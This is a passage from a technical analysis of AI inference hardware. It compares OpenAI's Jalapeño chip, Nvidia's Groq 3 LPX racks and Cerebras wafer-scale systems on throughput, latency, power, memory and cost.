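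Jalapeño's cores also differ from those in most AI chips. According to Shan and colleagues, other accelerators copy data into a local memory under software control, and cores stop at barriers until the copies finish. Jalapeño's cores have a conventional cache and can execute later instructions while an earlier one waits for data. This removes fixed delays, but the chip must fetch data before a core needs it, and a late fetch stalls the core. Good timing is hard to work out by hand, so OpenAI uses its coding system, Codex, to search for it. Some of the resulting programs run to about 3,000 lines.

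Jalapeño's support for **small matrix shapes** reduces padding. Like TPUs, it multiplies matrices in a systolic array, but it also handles smaller blocks. GPT-OSS has short attention vectors that fill at most a quarter of a recent TPU's array, so it should leave less of Jalapeño's array unused.

**A single pool of chips** handles both prefill and decode, so KV caches don't have to cross the network and chips don't sit idle in the wrong pool. Suppose an operator instead splits 100 chips equally between separate prefill and decode pools, and longer prompts then raise prefill to 60% of the work. The 50 prefill chips become the bottleneck, total output falls to 83% of what 100 interchangeable chips could deliver, and about 17 decode chips sit idle while still drawing power for memory and networking. Each Jalapeño chip instead turns off the blocks that the current phase doesn't need. The small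 draft model used for speculative decoding can also run on the same chips as the main model, so its predicted tokens don't have to move between pools.

This last choice is the most debatable. The simulations by Forys and colleagues favored separate pools, especially for agents. Shan and colleagues agree that separate pools can work better when demand is large, stable and predictable, and OpenAI's demand is certainly large. But the chips are identical, so OpenAI could later assign some to prefill and others to decode if traffic proved steady enough.

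The network between chips follows the same approach. Each chip has 600 GB/s for traffic within its rack and another 200 GB/s for traffic among up to 16 racks, or 2,048 chips. The faster links carry the frequent exchanges between chips working on the same matrix, while the slower ones suit messages between experts. Shan and colleagues estimate that this network makes up only about 10% of the system's cost, so OpenAI can afford to size it for much larger models.

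### The August results

OpenAI tested three open models on InferenceX, using prompts of about 8,000 tokens and outputs of about 1,000. The main comparison did not use speculative decoding on either chip. OpenAI counted both prompt and output tokens in throughput, then divided it by each package's rated power. Each cell below gives Jalapeño's result first and the GPU's second.

| | GPT-OSS 120B, vs GB200 | DeepSeek R1, vs GB300 | Kimi K2.5, vs GB300 |
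|---|---|---|---|
| Peak tokens/s per kW | 85,448 / 44,960 (1.9×) | 19,641 / 11,781 (1.7×) | 18,195 / 11,862 (1.5×) |
| Shortest full response | 1.03 / 1.80 s | 1.65 / 5.99 s | 1.56 / 5.31 s |
| Top speed per user, tokens/s | 1,459 / 535 | 700 / 169 | 694 / 182 |
| Tokens/s per kW at the GPU's top speed | 22,935 / 427 (54×) | 12,258 / 118 (104×) | 6,744 / 120 (56×) |

The last row shows such a large lead because it compares the chips at the speed where the GPU does worst. On DeepSeek R1, raising the speed to 169 tokens per second per user cuts the GB300's output per kilowatt to a hundredth of its peak, while Jalapeño's falls by only 38%. Multiplying Jalapeño's 1.67-fold lead at peak throughput by 100 and then by 0.62 gives the 104-fold lead. The figures imply that, at that speed, about nine GB300 packages were serving one user, while each Jalapeño was serving five or six.

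An operator who wanted 169 tokens per second from a GB300 would turn on speculative decoding, so the 104-fold lead at that speed has little practical meaning. OpenAI also compared Jalapeño without speculative decoding to a GB300 with it. ServeTheHome reports that Jalapeño's lead at peak throughput fell only slightly, to about 1.5 times, but its lead in response time fell from 3.6 times to 2.2. The lead at 169 tokens per second must have shrunk too, probably by a lot, because speculative decoding helps most when batches are small.

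Even so, the speed difference supports OpenAI's argument about waiting. DeepSeek R1 uses about 37 billion of its weights for each token, or 18.5 GB at 4 bits, which eight GB300 packages could read in about 0.3 milliseconds. The GB300 system took 5.9 milliseconds per token and Jalapeño took 1.4. If the GB300 system used about eight packages, faster memory could explain at most about 0.3 milliseconds of the 4.5-millisecond gap. The rest must come from shorter delays, either in the hardware or in software that OpenAI tuned more carefully for a single user.

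### Per watt, per package and per die

A package that produces more per watt can still produce less in total. The DeepSeek R1 result at peak throughput shows how much the choice of denominator matters:

| Tokens/s | Jalapeño | GB300 | Jalapeño ÷ GB300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per kilowatt of rated power | 19,641 | 11,781 | 1.67 |
| Per package (× 0.7 kW or 1.4 kW) | about 13,700 | about 16,500 | 0.83 |
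| Per compute die | about 13,700 | about 8,200 | 1.67 |

The first and last ratios match because both chips are rated at 700 watts per compute die. The lead per die comes from both design and manufacturing, since Nvidia's Blackwell uses an older process.

A Jalapeño package produces 17% less than a GB300 in this test despite having almost twice the bandwidth, probably because arithmetic limits output more than bandwidth does. Prompts make up eight-ninths of the tokens, and large batches keep the arithmetic units busy in decode too. Jalapeño has 11% less 4-bit arithmetic capacity than a GB300, which is close to the gap in output. Its extra bandwidth matters more at high speeds, where batches are smaller.

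Rated chip power also excludes much of the power the system uses. Shan and colleagues estimate that a rack of 128 Jalapeños draws 130 kilowatts and the neighboring rack of host processors draws about 31, which together come to roughly 1.25 kilowatts per Jalapeño. They say the total is similar to the draw of a GB300 rack, which holds 72 GPUs. If that rack draws 140 to 160 kilowatts, Jalapeño's per-watt lead when running DeepSeek R1 drops from 1.67 times to between 1.3 and 1.5 times.

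Jalapeño's sustained power draw in the tests was at most 550 watts. Using that figure would raise its calculated output to about 25,000 tokens per second per kilowatt, but a fair comparison with the GB300 would also need that chip's measured draw.

SemiAnalysis ran its own comparison based on the power the whole installation requires from the grid. Jalapeño still beat Blackwell in almost all cases, even though only the GPUs used speculative decoding. Its lead per watt therefore seems real, though smaller than the lead based on rated figures. Performance per watt also matters most to OpenAI, because it is short of data-center power.

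### How far to trust the results

OpenAI supplied all the numbers, but SemiAnalysis confirmed that answers produced on Jalapeño to GSM8K, a set of school math problems, were about as accurate as those produced on Nvidia's chips. The chip's speed therefore probably doesn't come from a trick that ruins the output, but nobody outside OpenAI has been able to test the chip freely.

The prompts were also short and had no follow-up turns. Long agent sessions would be a harder test, particularly for Jalapeño, which runs prefill and decode on the same chips, so reading one user's new text can delay other users' answers. The tested models are older and smaller than the largest open ones. Nvidia and AMD have published agent results for DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3, which are harder to get running on a new chip. OpenAI reports that Jalapeño's advantage grows on its own frontier models, but outsiders can't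 check that.

Other evidence suggests that the results will improve. OpenAI tested the first version of the chip, and Shan and colleagues report that a revised version already in the factory should deliver about 25% more performance per watt. Software changes also more than doubled throughput at some speeds in under two weeks.

### Against Rubin

Shan and colleagues consider Rubin a fairer comparison for Jalapeño than Blackwell. Jalapeño and Rubin taped out a month apart, use the same TSMC process and have the same generation of memory. Blackwell is a generation older, so a new custom chip should beat it.

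In their comparison, Jalapeño produced more output tokens per megawatt than Rubin and almost exactly as many per dollar. The Rubin figures, which CoreWeave published in July, include the benefit of speculative decoding, while Jalapeño again ran without it. If speculative decoding cut Jalapeño's cost per token by a factor of three to five, as Shan and colleagues estimate, Jalapeño would produce far more tokens per dollar than Rubin.

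The full gain isn't certain, because speculative decoding relies on spare arithmetic capacity and Jalapeño has less of it than Rubin. Jalapeño can do about 870 4-bit operations for every byte it reads from memory, compared with about 1,590 for Rubin, so it may reach its arithmetic limit sooner at moderate batch sizes. The Rubin results also came from an early system, so better software could raise them too.

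Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, makes the stronger claim that Jalapeño can run frontier models at half the cost of a GPU, according to Statementdog's transcript of the company's September earnings call, *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*. He didn't name the GPU or explain whether he meant the chip's price or the cost of each token. A chip that cost half as much as a Rubin package but produced half as many tokens would only match it in tokens per dollar.

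### From samples to gigawatts

Tan also said that Broadcom shipped Jalapeño chips in the quarter that ended on August 2. Those shipments were probably small, since Shan and colleagues wrote later in August that OpenAI had only engineering samples. OpenAI planned to begin deployment by the end of 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance*, OpenAI expected to have only a limited number of systems in place in 2026.

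The plans for later years are much larger. AllMind's *AVGO Q2 2026 Earnings Call* quotes Broadcom on a contractual commitment to deploy 1.3 gigawatts in 2027, part of an agreement for 10 gigawatts by 2029. At 1.25 kilowatts per chip, 1.3 gigawatts would power about a million Jalapeños, or somewhat fewer allowing for cooling. Broadcom expects more than 5 gigawatts of Jalapeño and its successor in 2028. SiliconANGLE's *Broadcom beats expectations as AI labs double down on custom chips* (2026) reports that the successor is approaching tape-out.

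Much of the 2027 capacity may not serve users until 2028. Shan and colleagues expect most of the 2027 production to come late in the year. In *Broadcom Q3 Results* (Millward, 2026), Tan acknowledges that customers may not be able to install chips as soon as they arrive, because data-center construction or memory supplies can fall behind.

In early December 2026, OpenAI was still arranging places to install its Jalapeño chips. The Information's *OpenAI in Talks to Put Its ‘Jalapeño’ AI Chips in SB Energy* reports negotiations over about 300 megawatts of Jalapeños, or roughly 240,000 chips, in a data center that OpenAI would lease. SoftBank, a major investor in OpenAI, owns most of SB Energy, the developer. SB Energy was seeking to borrow billions of dollars for the building, and Sina Finance's *OpenAI 商谈将其"Jalapeño"AI 芯片部署至* (2026) says lenders were discussing interest rates in the high teens.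 On an assumed loan of $3 billion, ten extra percentage points of interest would cost $300 million a year, or about $0.14 for every hour that each chip runs. The terms were not final, and OpenAI was also discussing other sites.

OpenAI has no plans to sell the chip. Roach (2026), in *OpenAI's custom Jalapeno AI inference ASIC is for OpenAI’s internal use*, reports that the company hasn't ruled out a wider release but expects to be occupied with its own needs for a long time. Other companies could still benefit if Jalapeño reduced OpenAI's purchases of GPUs, but OpenAI says it will continue to deploy Nvidia's chips widely for training and inference.

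## Groq's processors and the cost of holding a model in on-chip memory

Groq's chips use SRAM on the processor die as their main memory instead of HBM, whereas OpenAI's Jalapeño keeps HBM and shortens the path between it and the cores. Groq, founded by the former Google TPU engineer Jonathan Ross, calls its chip a language processing unit (LPU). Nvidia licensed the design in December 2025 and now sells the third generation, Groq 3, in 256-chip racks called Groq 3 LPX, which work alongside its Rubin GPUs.

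### Fast memory, and very little of it

SRAM is fast because its data travels a short distance over many wires, while data from HBM must pass through a limited number of connections at the processor's edge. But an SRAM cell usually takes six transistors to store one bit, while a DRAM cell takes one transistor and a capacitor. Groq 3 therefore has more memory bandwidth than Rubin but much less capacity, according to NVIDIA's specifications.

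| | Groq 3 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Memory per chip or package | 0.5 GB | 288 GB |
| Bandwidth per chip or package | 150 TB/s | 22 TB/s |
| Time to read all of it once | 3.3 microseconds | 13 milliseconds |
| Memory per rack | 128 GB | 20.7 TB |
| Bandwidth per rack | 40 PB/s | 1.6 PB/s |

A Groq chip has nearly seven times the bandwidth of a Rubin package but 1/576 of the memory. The 70 GB example model would fill 140 Groq chips, which could read their shares of it in parallel in 3.3 microseconds. If nothing else took time, one user could get 300,000 tokens per second.

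The exchanges between chips set a much lower limit on speed. Erdil counts 320 exchanges per token for an 80-layer model spread over many chips. Tom's Hardware reports a delay of 350 nanoseconds between two Groq chips, so the exchanges take at least 0.11 milliseconds per token. This caps the speed at about 8,900 tokens per second, which is still far above what GPUs reach.

### A thousand chips for a trillion parameters

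A model with a trillion parameters takes up 500 GB at 4 bits each. Holding it in SRAM requires 1,000 Groq chips, or four full racks, which would have only 12 GB left for all users' KV caches combined. Each Groq chip is a single die close to the largest size a factory can print. Two Rubin packages can hold the same weights in HBM, with four large processor dies instead of 1,000.

The model needs twice as many of the current chips, which support number formats only down to 8 bits, according to ServeTheHome's *Decoding the Future of Inference At NVIDIA*. At that precision the model takes up 1,000 GB and fills 2,000 chips in eight racks. Nvidia hasn't published the chip's power draw, but More Than Moore's *NVIDIA Introduces Groq LP30 and LPX Nodes* mentions one analyst's unconfirmed figure of 600 watts per chip. If that is right, the chips holding one copy of the model would need about 1.2 megawatts.

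KV caches make the memory shortage worse. With the 70 GB example model loaded, an LPX rack has 58 GB left, enough for 58 conversations with 1 GB of cache each. A Rubin rack with one copy of the model has room for about 20,700. Reading all of its memory takes 13 milliseconds, so each conversation could get up to 76 tokens per second, or about 1.6 million in total. To match that total, the LPX rack would have to generate about 27,000 tokens per second for each of its 58 conversations, three times the limit set by the exchanges. The example ignores the Rubin rack's network delays, but they would have to be very large to reverse the result.

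A long agent session on Llama 3 70B needs about 48 GB of cache at the median AgentX prompt length, so the rack would have room for only one. Each rack also has 12 TB of DDR5 memory, which can hold more caches but is far slower than SRAM.

Newer manufacturing processes have not helped much to increase on-chip memory. Groq's first chip had 230 MB of SRAM on a 14-nanometer process. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026) report in *Nvidia* that the third generation uses Samsung's 4-nanometer process, but its SRAM capacity has only slightly more than doubled.

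### A schedule fixed in advance

Groq's compiler sets the timing of every computation and data transfer before a program starts. The chip leaves out the caches and branch prediction of ordinary processors because a cache miss or a wrong prediction would change how long a step takes.

The layout of the die makes this possible. Patel and colleagues describe it as a row of strips, each dedicated to storing data, multiplying matrices, doing simpler arithmetic or rearranging data. Data moves across the strips in blocks of 320 bytes, while instructions move along each strip. Every operation takes a known number of clock cycles, so the compiler can time a block to reach a unit just as the unit becomes free.

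The schedule also covers the links between chips. Hardware corrects the drift between their clocks so hundreds of chips can follow a common timetable. According to NVIDIA, a chip can send 320 columns of a result matrix as soon as it has computed them, without waiting for the rest, so the next chip starts earlier. In the production rack that Patel and colleagues describe, each chip connects directly to the 15 others in its tray and to one chip in each of the 15 other trays, so any chip can reach any other in at most two hops.

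Even a medium-sized model needs more than a hundred chips, so this design depends heavily on the links between them. According to Patel and colleagues, Groq never shipped its second generation because the links couldn't run at their intended speed.

A fixed schedule also makes power use predictable. When many circuits start work at once, the supply voltage briefly sags, and it overshoots when they stop. The Groq system can request current from the power regulators in advance. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA’s Groq 3 LPU Accelerators for Heterogeneous AI Compute* (2026), a report from the Hot Chips conference, says this reduces the sag by 60%. The compiler can also spread work over the die to avoid hot spots. Steadier power might let an operator keep a smaller reserve for peaks, but Nvidia has given no figure for data center savings.

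GPUs don't follow the schedule that Groq's chips run on, so the two can't be wired together directly. Nvidia places reprogrammable chips (FPGAs) between them to convert Groq's signals to Ethernet and compensate for differences in timing.

### What Nvidia bought

Legally, Groq's deal with Nvidia was a license combined with hiring, though news reports often describe it as a $20 billion acquisition. The $20 billion figure comes from CNBC, and ITdaily's *Nvidia closes licensing agreement with Groq for 20 billion dollars* adds that Nvidia denied acquiring the company. Groq's announcement, as quoted in IEEE ComSoc's *Groq and Nvidia in non-exclusive AI Inference technology licensing agreement* (2025), describes the license as non-exclusive. Ross, Groq's president Sunny Madra and other staff moved to Nvidia, while Groq remained an independent company under a new chief executive and kept running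 its cloud service.

Nvidia agreed to pay about $17 billion, with $13 billion paid at closing and $4 billion due within a year, according to its *2026 Annual Report* (2026). It bought no shares in Groq, no existing products and no customer contracts. It valued the developed technology at $2.5 billion and recorded $14.4 billion as goodwill, mainly for the workforce and the technology's future development. Companies normally record goodwill when they buy a business, so the accounts suggest that Nvidia got most of what an acquisition would have given it, and that it paid mainly for Groq's employees.

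Patel and colleagues think regulators would probably have blocked an outright purchase because of Nvidia's market share. The license also avoided a long closing process, and Nvidia presented a combined system less than four months later. Nvidia did not help design the Groq 3 chip. In Nvidia's plans, the new product replaced Rubin CPX, a long-context companion chip announced in 2025.

Groq is now an Nvidia customer and plans to be among the first to offer LPX racks through its cloud. Nebius was the first cloud company to adopt them.

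### How GPUs and Groq chips share the work

Patel and colleagues argue that Groq's chips are uneconomical for serving tokens at scale on their own, because weights fill the SRAM and leave little room for users' caches. Nvidia's answer is to keep the caches on GPUs. In the arrangement it promotes most for very large models, the two kinds of chip share every layer. NVIDIA describes the process as follows:

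1. Nvidia's routing software, Dynamo, sends the prompt to Rubin GPUs. They do the prefill and keep the KV cache in HBM.
2. To write a token, the GPUs compute attention for the first layer, which requires reading the cache.
3. They send the result, a short list of numbers, to the Groq chips that hold the experts chosen for that token.
4. Those chips run the expert networks from SRAM and send the output back.
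5. The GPUs start on the next layer, and the cycle repeats until the token is complete.

The system divides users into small groups. While the Groq chips run the expert layers for one group, the GPUs can compute attention for another, so neither has to sit idle. This raises total output, but each token must still make every crossing between the two kinds of chip. At 400 tokens per second per user, each token must be finished in 2.5 milliseconds. A model with DeepSeek-V3's 58 expert layers would need 116 crossings in that time, two per layer, which leaves about 22 microseconds for each crossing and its associated work.

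Patel and colleagues point out that moving the experts to Groq chips frees HBM for more KV caches. This helps a lot when a model occupies only a few GPUs, but on a full Rubin rack, one copy of a trillion-parameter model at 4 bits takes up just 2.4% of the HBM. Bandwidth doesn't explain much of the gain either, because a Rubin rack can read all the 4-bit weights of a two-trillion-parameter model in about 0.6 milliseconds, a quarter of the time available per token at 400 tokens per second. A large gain would therefore have to come mostly from shorter delays within the expert layers, where small batches suit Groq's fixed schedule.

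The Groq chips can instead run a small draft model for speculative decoding, while the GPUs run the main model and check the draft model's guesses. Each side keeps its own KV cache, and only the guessed tokens pass between them. According to Patel and colleagues, a draft model takes up tens of gigabytes, so one rack can hold it. They expect speculative decoding to yield about 1.5 to 2 tokens per pass of the main model. The main model's speed on the GPUs still limits how fast the system generates text, but this setup needs far fewer Groq chips and much less traffic.

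If a model is small enough to fit in the Groq chips' SRAM, the GPUs can handle just the prefill and pass on the KV cache once per turn. The Groq chips then do all of the decoding. Nvidia doesn't prescribe a ratio of LPX racks to GPU racks, because the ratio depends on which arrangement an operator uses and how much its customers will pay for speed.

### The Gemma test

The first outside measurement came in August 2026, when Nvidia announced that LPX was in full production. Artificial Analysis tested Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, with 100,000 tokens of context. The median speed was 3,431 tokens per second, about four times that of the next-fastest public service, which reached 870. With 10,000 tokens of context the speed was 3,382, so the longer context did not slow the model down. At 3,431 tokens per second, a 5,000-token answer takes about 1.5 seconds, compared with 50 seconds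 at 100 tokens per second.

The fourfold lead comes from tests run under different conditions. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX Enters Full Production* notes that Nvidia's result came from a private, pre-release system, while the others came from live commercial services. According to Tom's Hardware, the test sent 50 requests one after another, so each ran alone on the system. The rival services were also handling other customers. Artificial Analysis's *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* states that the firm normally measures under concurrent load because this better represents production performance.

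The model is also an easy case for LPX. All 31 billion parameters are active for every token, which makes it slow on ordinary hardware, but at 8 bits they fit on 62 chips. The result shows that the design is extremely fast when a model fits in one rack, but it doesn't show how the design performs on the trillion-parameter models Nvidia is promoting it for.

Even here, memory bandwidth was far from limiting the speed. Each token took about 290 microseconds, while an LPX rack can read its entire SRAM in just over three microseconds. Most of the time must have gone to communication between chips, arithmetic and other delays.

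In Nvidia's own test on coding questions, the same model generated a median of 4,767 tokens per second, and a fifth of the answers were generated at more than 5,500. On a chip with fixed timing, such variation probably means the system used speculative decoding, which works better when the text is easy to predict. On stage, Nvidia also showed a speed of 10,996 tokens per second, which its presenter described as self-reported.

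The Gemma test measured neither total output nor power. At 600 watts per chip, a full rack's chips would draw 154 kilowatts. Serving one user at 3,431 tokens per second would yield 0.02 tokens per joule, or 0.09 if only the 62 chips needed to hold the weights were running. The example GPU from earlier yields 0.11 with one user, on a model more than twice as large. Serving more users at once would raise LPX's figure, but nobody has published by how much.

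### The 35-fold projection

Nvidia's main efficiency claim is a projection that Vera Rubin with LPX will deliver up to 35 times as many tokens per megawatt as GB200. It applies to serving a two-trillion-parameter mixture-of-experts model with 400,000 tokens of context at about 400 tokens per second per user. For a model of this size, Nvidia's August results included only another projection.

Much of the ratio comes from using GB200 as the baseline. In the InferenceX results, GB200 doesn't reach even 300 tokens per second on the much smaller DeepSeek R1. At 400 tokens per second on a far larger model with a very long context, its output per megawatt would be close to zero, so almost any newer system would have a huge lead. The comparison also combines two changes, from Blackwell to Rubin and from GPUs alone to GPUs with Groq chips. Nvidia projects up to 5 times GB200's revenue per megawatt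 for Vera Rubin alone and up to 10 times with LPX, which partly separates the two effects.

If Groq chips hold nearly all of a two-trillion-parameter model at 8 bits, one copy takes about 4,000 chips in 16 racks. At 600 watts each, the chips alone would draw 2.4 megawatts. The system would deliver good output per megawatt only if the operator filled it with many users who want very fast answers.

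### Fast tokens against many tokens

Curves that NVIDIA presented at Hot Chips show that combining Rubin GPUs with Groq chips still involves a tradeoff between speed and throughput, although the company wrote that same week that the combination is designed to "eliminate the traditional tradeoff between speed and throughput". ServeTheHome reports that moving more work to the Groq chips raises the speed per user, with up to a fivefold improvement at the fastest settings, but lowers total output per watt. GPUs alone remain the most efficient choice for bulk work, such as processing a large archive of documents overnight.

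Operators might still prefer the fast settings because they can charge more for the tokens. In its revenue model, Nvidia assumes that a million tokens from the two-trillion-parameter model sell for $6 with 128,000 tokens of context, $45 in a premium tier with 400,000, and $150 in a top tier with the same context as the premium tier. The extra $105 in the top tier is presumably for speed. At these prices, an operator could move a megawatt from the $6 tier to the $45 tier, produce 87% fewer tokens and earn the same revenue. If output fell by less than that and the hardware cost no more, the move would be profitable.

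Whether LPX raises the world's token output therefore depends on how operators would otherwise use the same power. If customers already insist on 400 tokens per second, and operators would otherwise serve them with GPUs running nearly empty batches, Groq chips could produce more tokens from the same electricity. If the racks instead take power from slower bulk service, revenue rises but token output falls. Agents make token output harder to interpret, because faster answers let a person or a program finish more work in a day even if the data center produces fewer tokens.

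Nvidia plans to ease the memory shortage in two steps. The next version, LP35, due in 2027, adds support for 4-bit numbers, so a trillion-parameter model would need four racks instead of eight. For LP40, due in 2028, Patel and colleagues expect DRAM stacked directly on the processor, with slightly lower bandwidth and slightly longer delays than SRAM. The chip would no longer hold everything in SRAM, but its designers would still keep memory as close to the arithmetic circuits as they can.

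## Cerebras and wafer-scale processors

When a model is spread over hundreds of Groq chips, generating each token requires hundreds of exchanges between them. Cerebras, a company in Sunnyvale, California, uses far fewer chips by making each one much larger. A chip factory normally prints many copies of a processor on a silicon wafer and cuts them apart. Cerebras instead makes almost the whole wafer into one processor, the Wafer Scale Engine (WSE). The current design, WSE-3, has 44 GB of SRAM, the same amount as 88 Groq chips. It can also train models, but Cerebras now sells it mainly for fast inference.

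### Making one processor from a wafer

A lithography machine can print at most about 858 square millimeters at a time. To fill a Cerebras wafer, it prints the same pattern 84 times in a 12-by-7 grid. The strips between the patterns, called scribe lines, normally stay empty because a saw will cut along them. Cerebras instead runs wires across them (Xie, Nanos and Kan, 2026, *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please*). Each die's edge lines up with its neighbor's, and a mesh network joins all the cores on a square of silicon 21.5 centimeters wide. SIGOPS's academic overview, *Wafer-Scale AI Compute*, estimates that sending a bit between dies takes tenths of a picojoule on a wafer, compared with tens of picojoules between separate chips.

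Defects would ruin almost any processor this large if every part had to work. Suppose a wafer has 100 randomly placed defects. If the factory cut it into 84 large chips, only about 26 would be flawless. Cerebras divides the wafer into 970,000 tiny cores, so the same defects would disable roughly 100 cores, and the design needs only 900,000. The network routes around the bad ones. Cerebras also orders custom masks for the upper wiring layers of each batch of wafers, which adds noticeably to the cost. Xie and colleagues report that nearly every wafer ends up in a working server.

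Power has to reach the whole wafer evenly. A WSE-3 draws about 25 kilowatts at roughly one volt, which means about 25,000 amperes, and delivering that much current from the edges would waste a lot of power as heat. Cerebras instead puts 84 power converters on the far side of the circuit board, one behind each die, so the current travels straight through the board. In the newer CS-4 system, the converters sit about half a millimeter from the wafer, compared with about 50 millimeters on a GPU board, according to Cerebras' *Ultrafast Frontier Inference* (2026).

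**Cooling** is hard partly because silicon and circuit board expand at different rates as they warm up. Across the wafer's 21.5-centimeter width, the mismatch could crack a conventional package. Cerebras puts a flexible connector between the two and presses a polished copper cold plate against the wafer's other side, where it can slide slightly. The CS-3 system needs about 4 liters of coolant per minute for each kilowatt, nearly three times as much as Nvidia's GB200 rack. It also needs coolant at about 21°C, while Nvidia's racks can use coolant at 45°C. Cerebras's Oklahoma City data center therefore relies on a large chiller plant, whose electricity use isn't included in the system's rated power.

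The repeated pattern also explains the wafer's main weakness, its slow connection to other hardware. All 84 dies must be identical for their wires to meet. If Cerebras added circuits for external links, it would have to add them to every die, and the circuits on the middle dies would take up space without reaching an edge. A WSE-3 can exchange only 150 GB/s with other hardware, while a single Blackwell GPU can exchange six times as much and a Groq chip eight times as much.

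### CS-3 and CS-4

Cerebras sells the wafer inside complete systems. The CS-3 holds one wafer, and the CS-4, announced in August 2026, holds three in a rack. The CS-4 contains no new silicon design. According to *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4* (Xie, Shan and Chu, 2026), Cerebras doubled the clock speed by supplying much more power to the same wafer.

| Per wafer | CS-3 | CS-4 |
|---|---|---|
| SRAM | 44 GB | 44 GB |
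| Memory bandwidth | 21 PB/s | 43 PB/s |
| 16-bit arithmetic | 15.6 petaFLOPS | about 31 petaFLOPS |
| Link to other hardware | 150 GB/s | 300 GB/s |
| Delay between wafers | 5 microseconds | 2–3 microseconds |
| Power | 23–27 kW | 42–45 kW |
| Estimated cost of parts | $450,000 | probably similar |

Cerebras advertises 125 petaFLOPS for WSE-3 by assuming that the chip can skip seven of every eight operations. Without that assumption, the figure is one-eighth as large. The CS-4 power figure of about 42–45 kilowatts per wafer is a third of the 125–135 kilowatts that Xie and colleagues give for the rack. ServeTheHome's *Cerebras Intros Faster WSE-3 Turbo Processor and First Rack-Scale CS-4 System* (2026) infers a higher figure, about 54 kilowatts per wafer.

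TSMC charges Cerebras around $20,000 for each wafer, less than 5% of the estimated cost of parts. Custom masks, power converters, cooling and a companion server with 6 TB of ordinary memory make up much of the rest. Cerebras doesn't publish a list price, but Xie and colleagues compare one wafer with about $1 million worth of GPUs.

### A token's path through several wafers

Llama 3 70B takes up 140 GB at 16-bit precision, so Cerebras spreads it over four wafers. Because the links between wafers are too slow for them to work on the same layer, each wafer holds about 20 consecutive layers of the model's 80, an arrangement called pipeline parallelism.

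1. During prefill, each wafer stores the keys and values for its own layers in its own SRAM. The KV cache is therefore divided among the wafers in the same way as the weights.
2. To write a token, the first wafer runs its 20 layers, reading weights and cache from SRAM next to the cores.
3. It sends the result to the second wafer. This is a list of 8,192 numbers, only 16 KB, so the transfer itself takes 0.1 microseconds and the delay of the link takes 5.
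4. The third and fourth wafers do the same with their layers. The system then picks the token and sends it back to the first wafer to start the next one.

With a single user, three of the four wafers are always idle. Keeping them all busy takes at least four requests, each at a different stage, and a model on 40 wafers needs at least 40. Adding wafers makes room for a larger model or more users but doesn't make any one answer faster.

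Every request also needs its own cache in the same SRAM. The weights leave 36 GB free on the four wafers. That is enough for 27 conversations of 4,000 tokens, but a single conversation of 128,000 tokens needs 43 GB. The system can move caches to the companion server, but it has to bring them back over the slow link before the wafers can use them.

A 500 GB model, such as one with a trillion 4-bit weights, needs at least 12 wafers. Twelve would leave 28 GB for all users' caches. In CS-3 systems, the 12 wafers would draw about 300 kilowatts and cost $5.4 million in parts. In CS-4 systems, they would fill four racks and draw about 520 kilowatts.

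For real agent traffic, caches can take up as much SRAM as the model. Xie and colleagues calculate that DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters and a heavily compressed cache, needs at least about 20 wafers, and about 40 to serve 256 requests at once, because the caches need the extra space. In May 2026, Cerebras's public service accepted at most 128,000 tokens of context, and almost half of the 432,000 coding-agent requests collected by SemiAnalysis were longer than that.

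### How fast it is

Most of the published evidence on Cerebras concerns the speed that one user gets.

| Model | Tokens/s per user | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, August 2024 | 450 | Artificial Analysis |
| 70-billion-parameter Llama, October 2024 | 2,100 | Artificial Analysis |
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, 2026 | up to 2,000 | SemiAnalysis |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026 | 750 | Cerebras |

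Cerebras presented the first result at the Hot Chips conference (Cerebras, 2024) and announced the second about two months later. An improvement that quick must have come mostly from software. ServeTheHome thinks the runner-up in the Gemma test of Nvidia's Groq rack, at 870 tokens per second, was also running on a CS-3.

Memory bandwidth now has little effect on these speeds. At 2,100 tokens per second, each token takes 476 microseconds. Four CS-3 wafers need about 7 microseconds to read the Llama weights, 9 for the arithmetic at peak rate and 20 for the delays between wafers. The other 440 or so must go mostly to passing partial results between cores and synchronizing them. A CS-4 wafer does have 2,000 times the memory bandwidth of a Rubin GPU, as Cerebras claims, but that ratio is almost no guide to how much faster the answers arrive. The doubled clock is more useful because it also speeds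 up the on-wafer network.

According to Xie and colleagues, GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark has the same architecture as GPT-OSS 120B, which ran at 1,459 tokens per second on Jalapeño without speculative decoding. The wafer's top speed of 2,000 tokens per second is only 37% higher, even though Jalapeño uses HBM.

Cerebras (2026) advertises CS-4 as up to 30 times faster than GPU systems, based on Artificial Analysis data and its own tests. Xie and colleagues find this plausible. They expect CS-4 to generate nearly 4,000 tokens per second on frontier models, compared with a realistic 100 on Blackwell GPUs. But they also put CS-3 at 2,000 on such models, and the only published CS-3 speed for a frontier model is 750, for GPT-5.6 Sol. If CS-4 is roughly twice as fast as CS-3, as their figures imply, it would generate about 1,500 tokens per second on that model, or 15 times the Blackwell figure.

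Cerebras also says CS-4 can exceed 1,000 tokens per second on models with more than 10 trillion parameters, an extrapolation from internal tests. At 4 bits per parameter, such a model needs 114 wafers, and the delays between them add up to 0.23 milliseconds per token, so the claim is at least possible. Cerebras' product page, *The Fastest AI Just Got Faster*, raises the size to 50 trillion parameters. A model that large would need about 570 wafers, and the delays between them alone would add up to 1.1 milliseconds, which is too slow for 1,000 tokens per second unless speculative decoding yields more than one token per pass.

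### Leaving prefill to other chips

The wafer is inefficient at prefill, the processing of prompts. It does about 0.6 teraFLOPS per watt at 16 bits, compared with 11 for a GB300 at 4 bits. The difference in number format accounts for only part of this gap.

In March 2026, Amazon and Cerebras announced a system that splits inference between their chips. Amazon's Trainium chips process the prompt and build the KV cache, Amazon's network carries the cache to Cerebras's wafers, and the wafers generate the answer. Moving the 43 GB cache of a long Llama conversation to four CS-3 wafers would take about 70 milliseconds, while newer models with compressed caches need only a few milliseconds. Cerebras (2026) expects the service to reach customers through Amazon Bedrock, AWS's platform for AI models, in the first quarter of 2027. Cerebras is also building a similar system with AMD's GPUs.

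AMD expects the combination to deliver up to five times as many tokens per second per watt. If prefill takes 80% of a wafer's time, moving it to other chips would let the wafer generate five times as many tokens. But a fair per-watt comparison must also include the power those other chips use.

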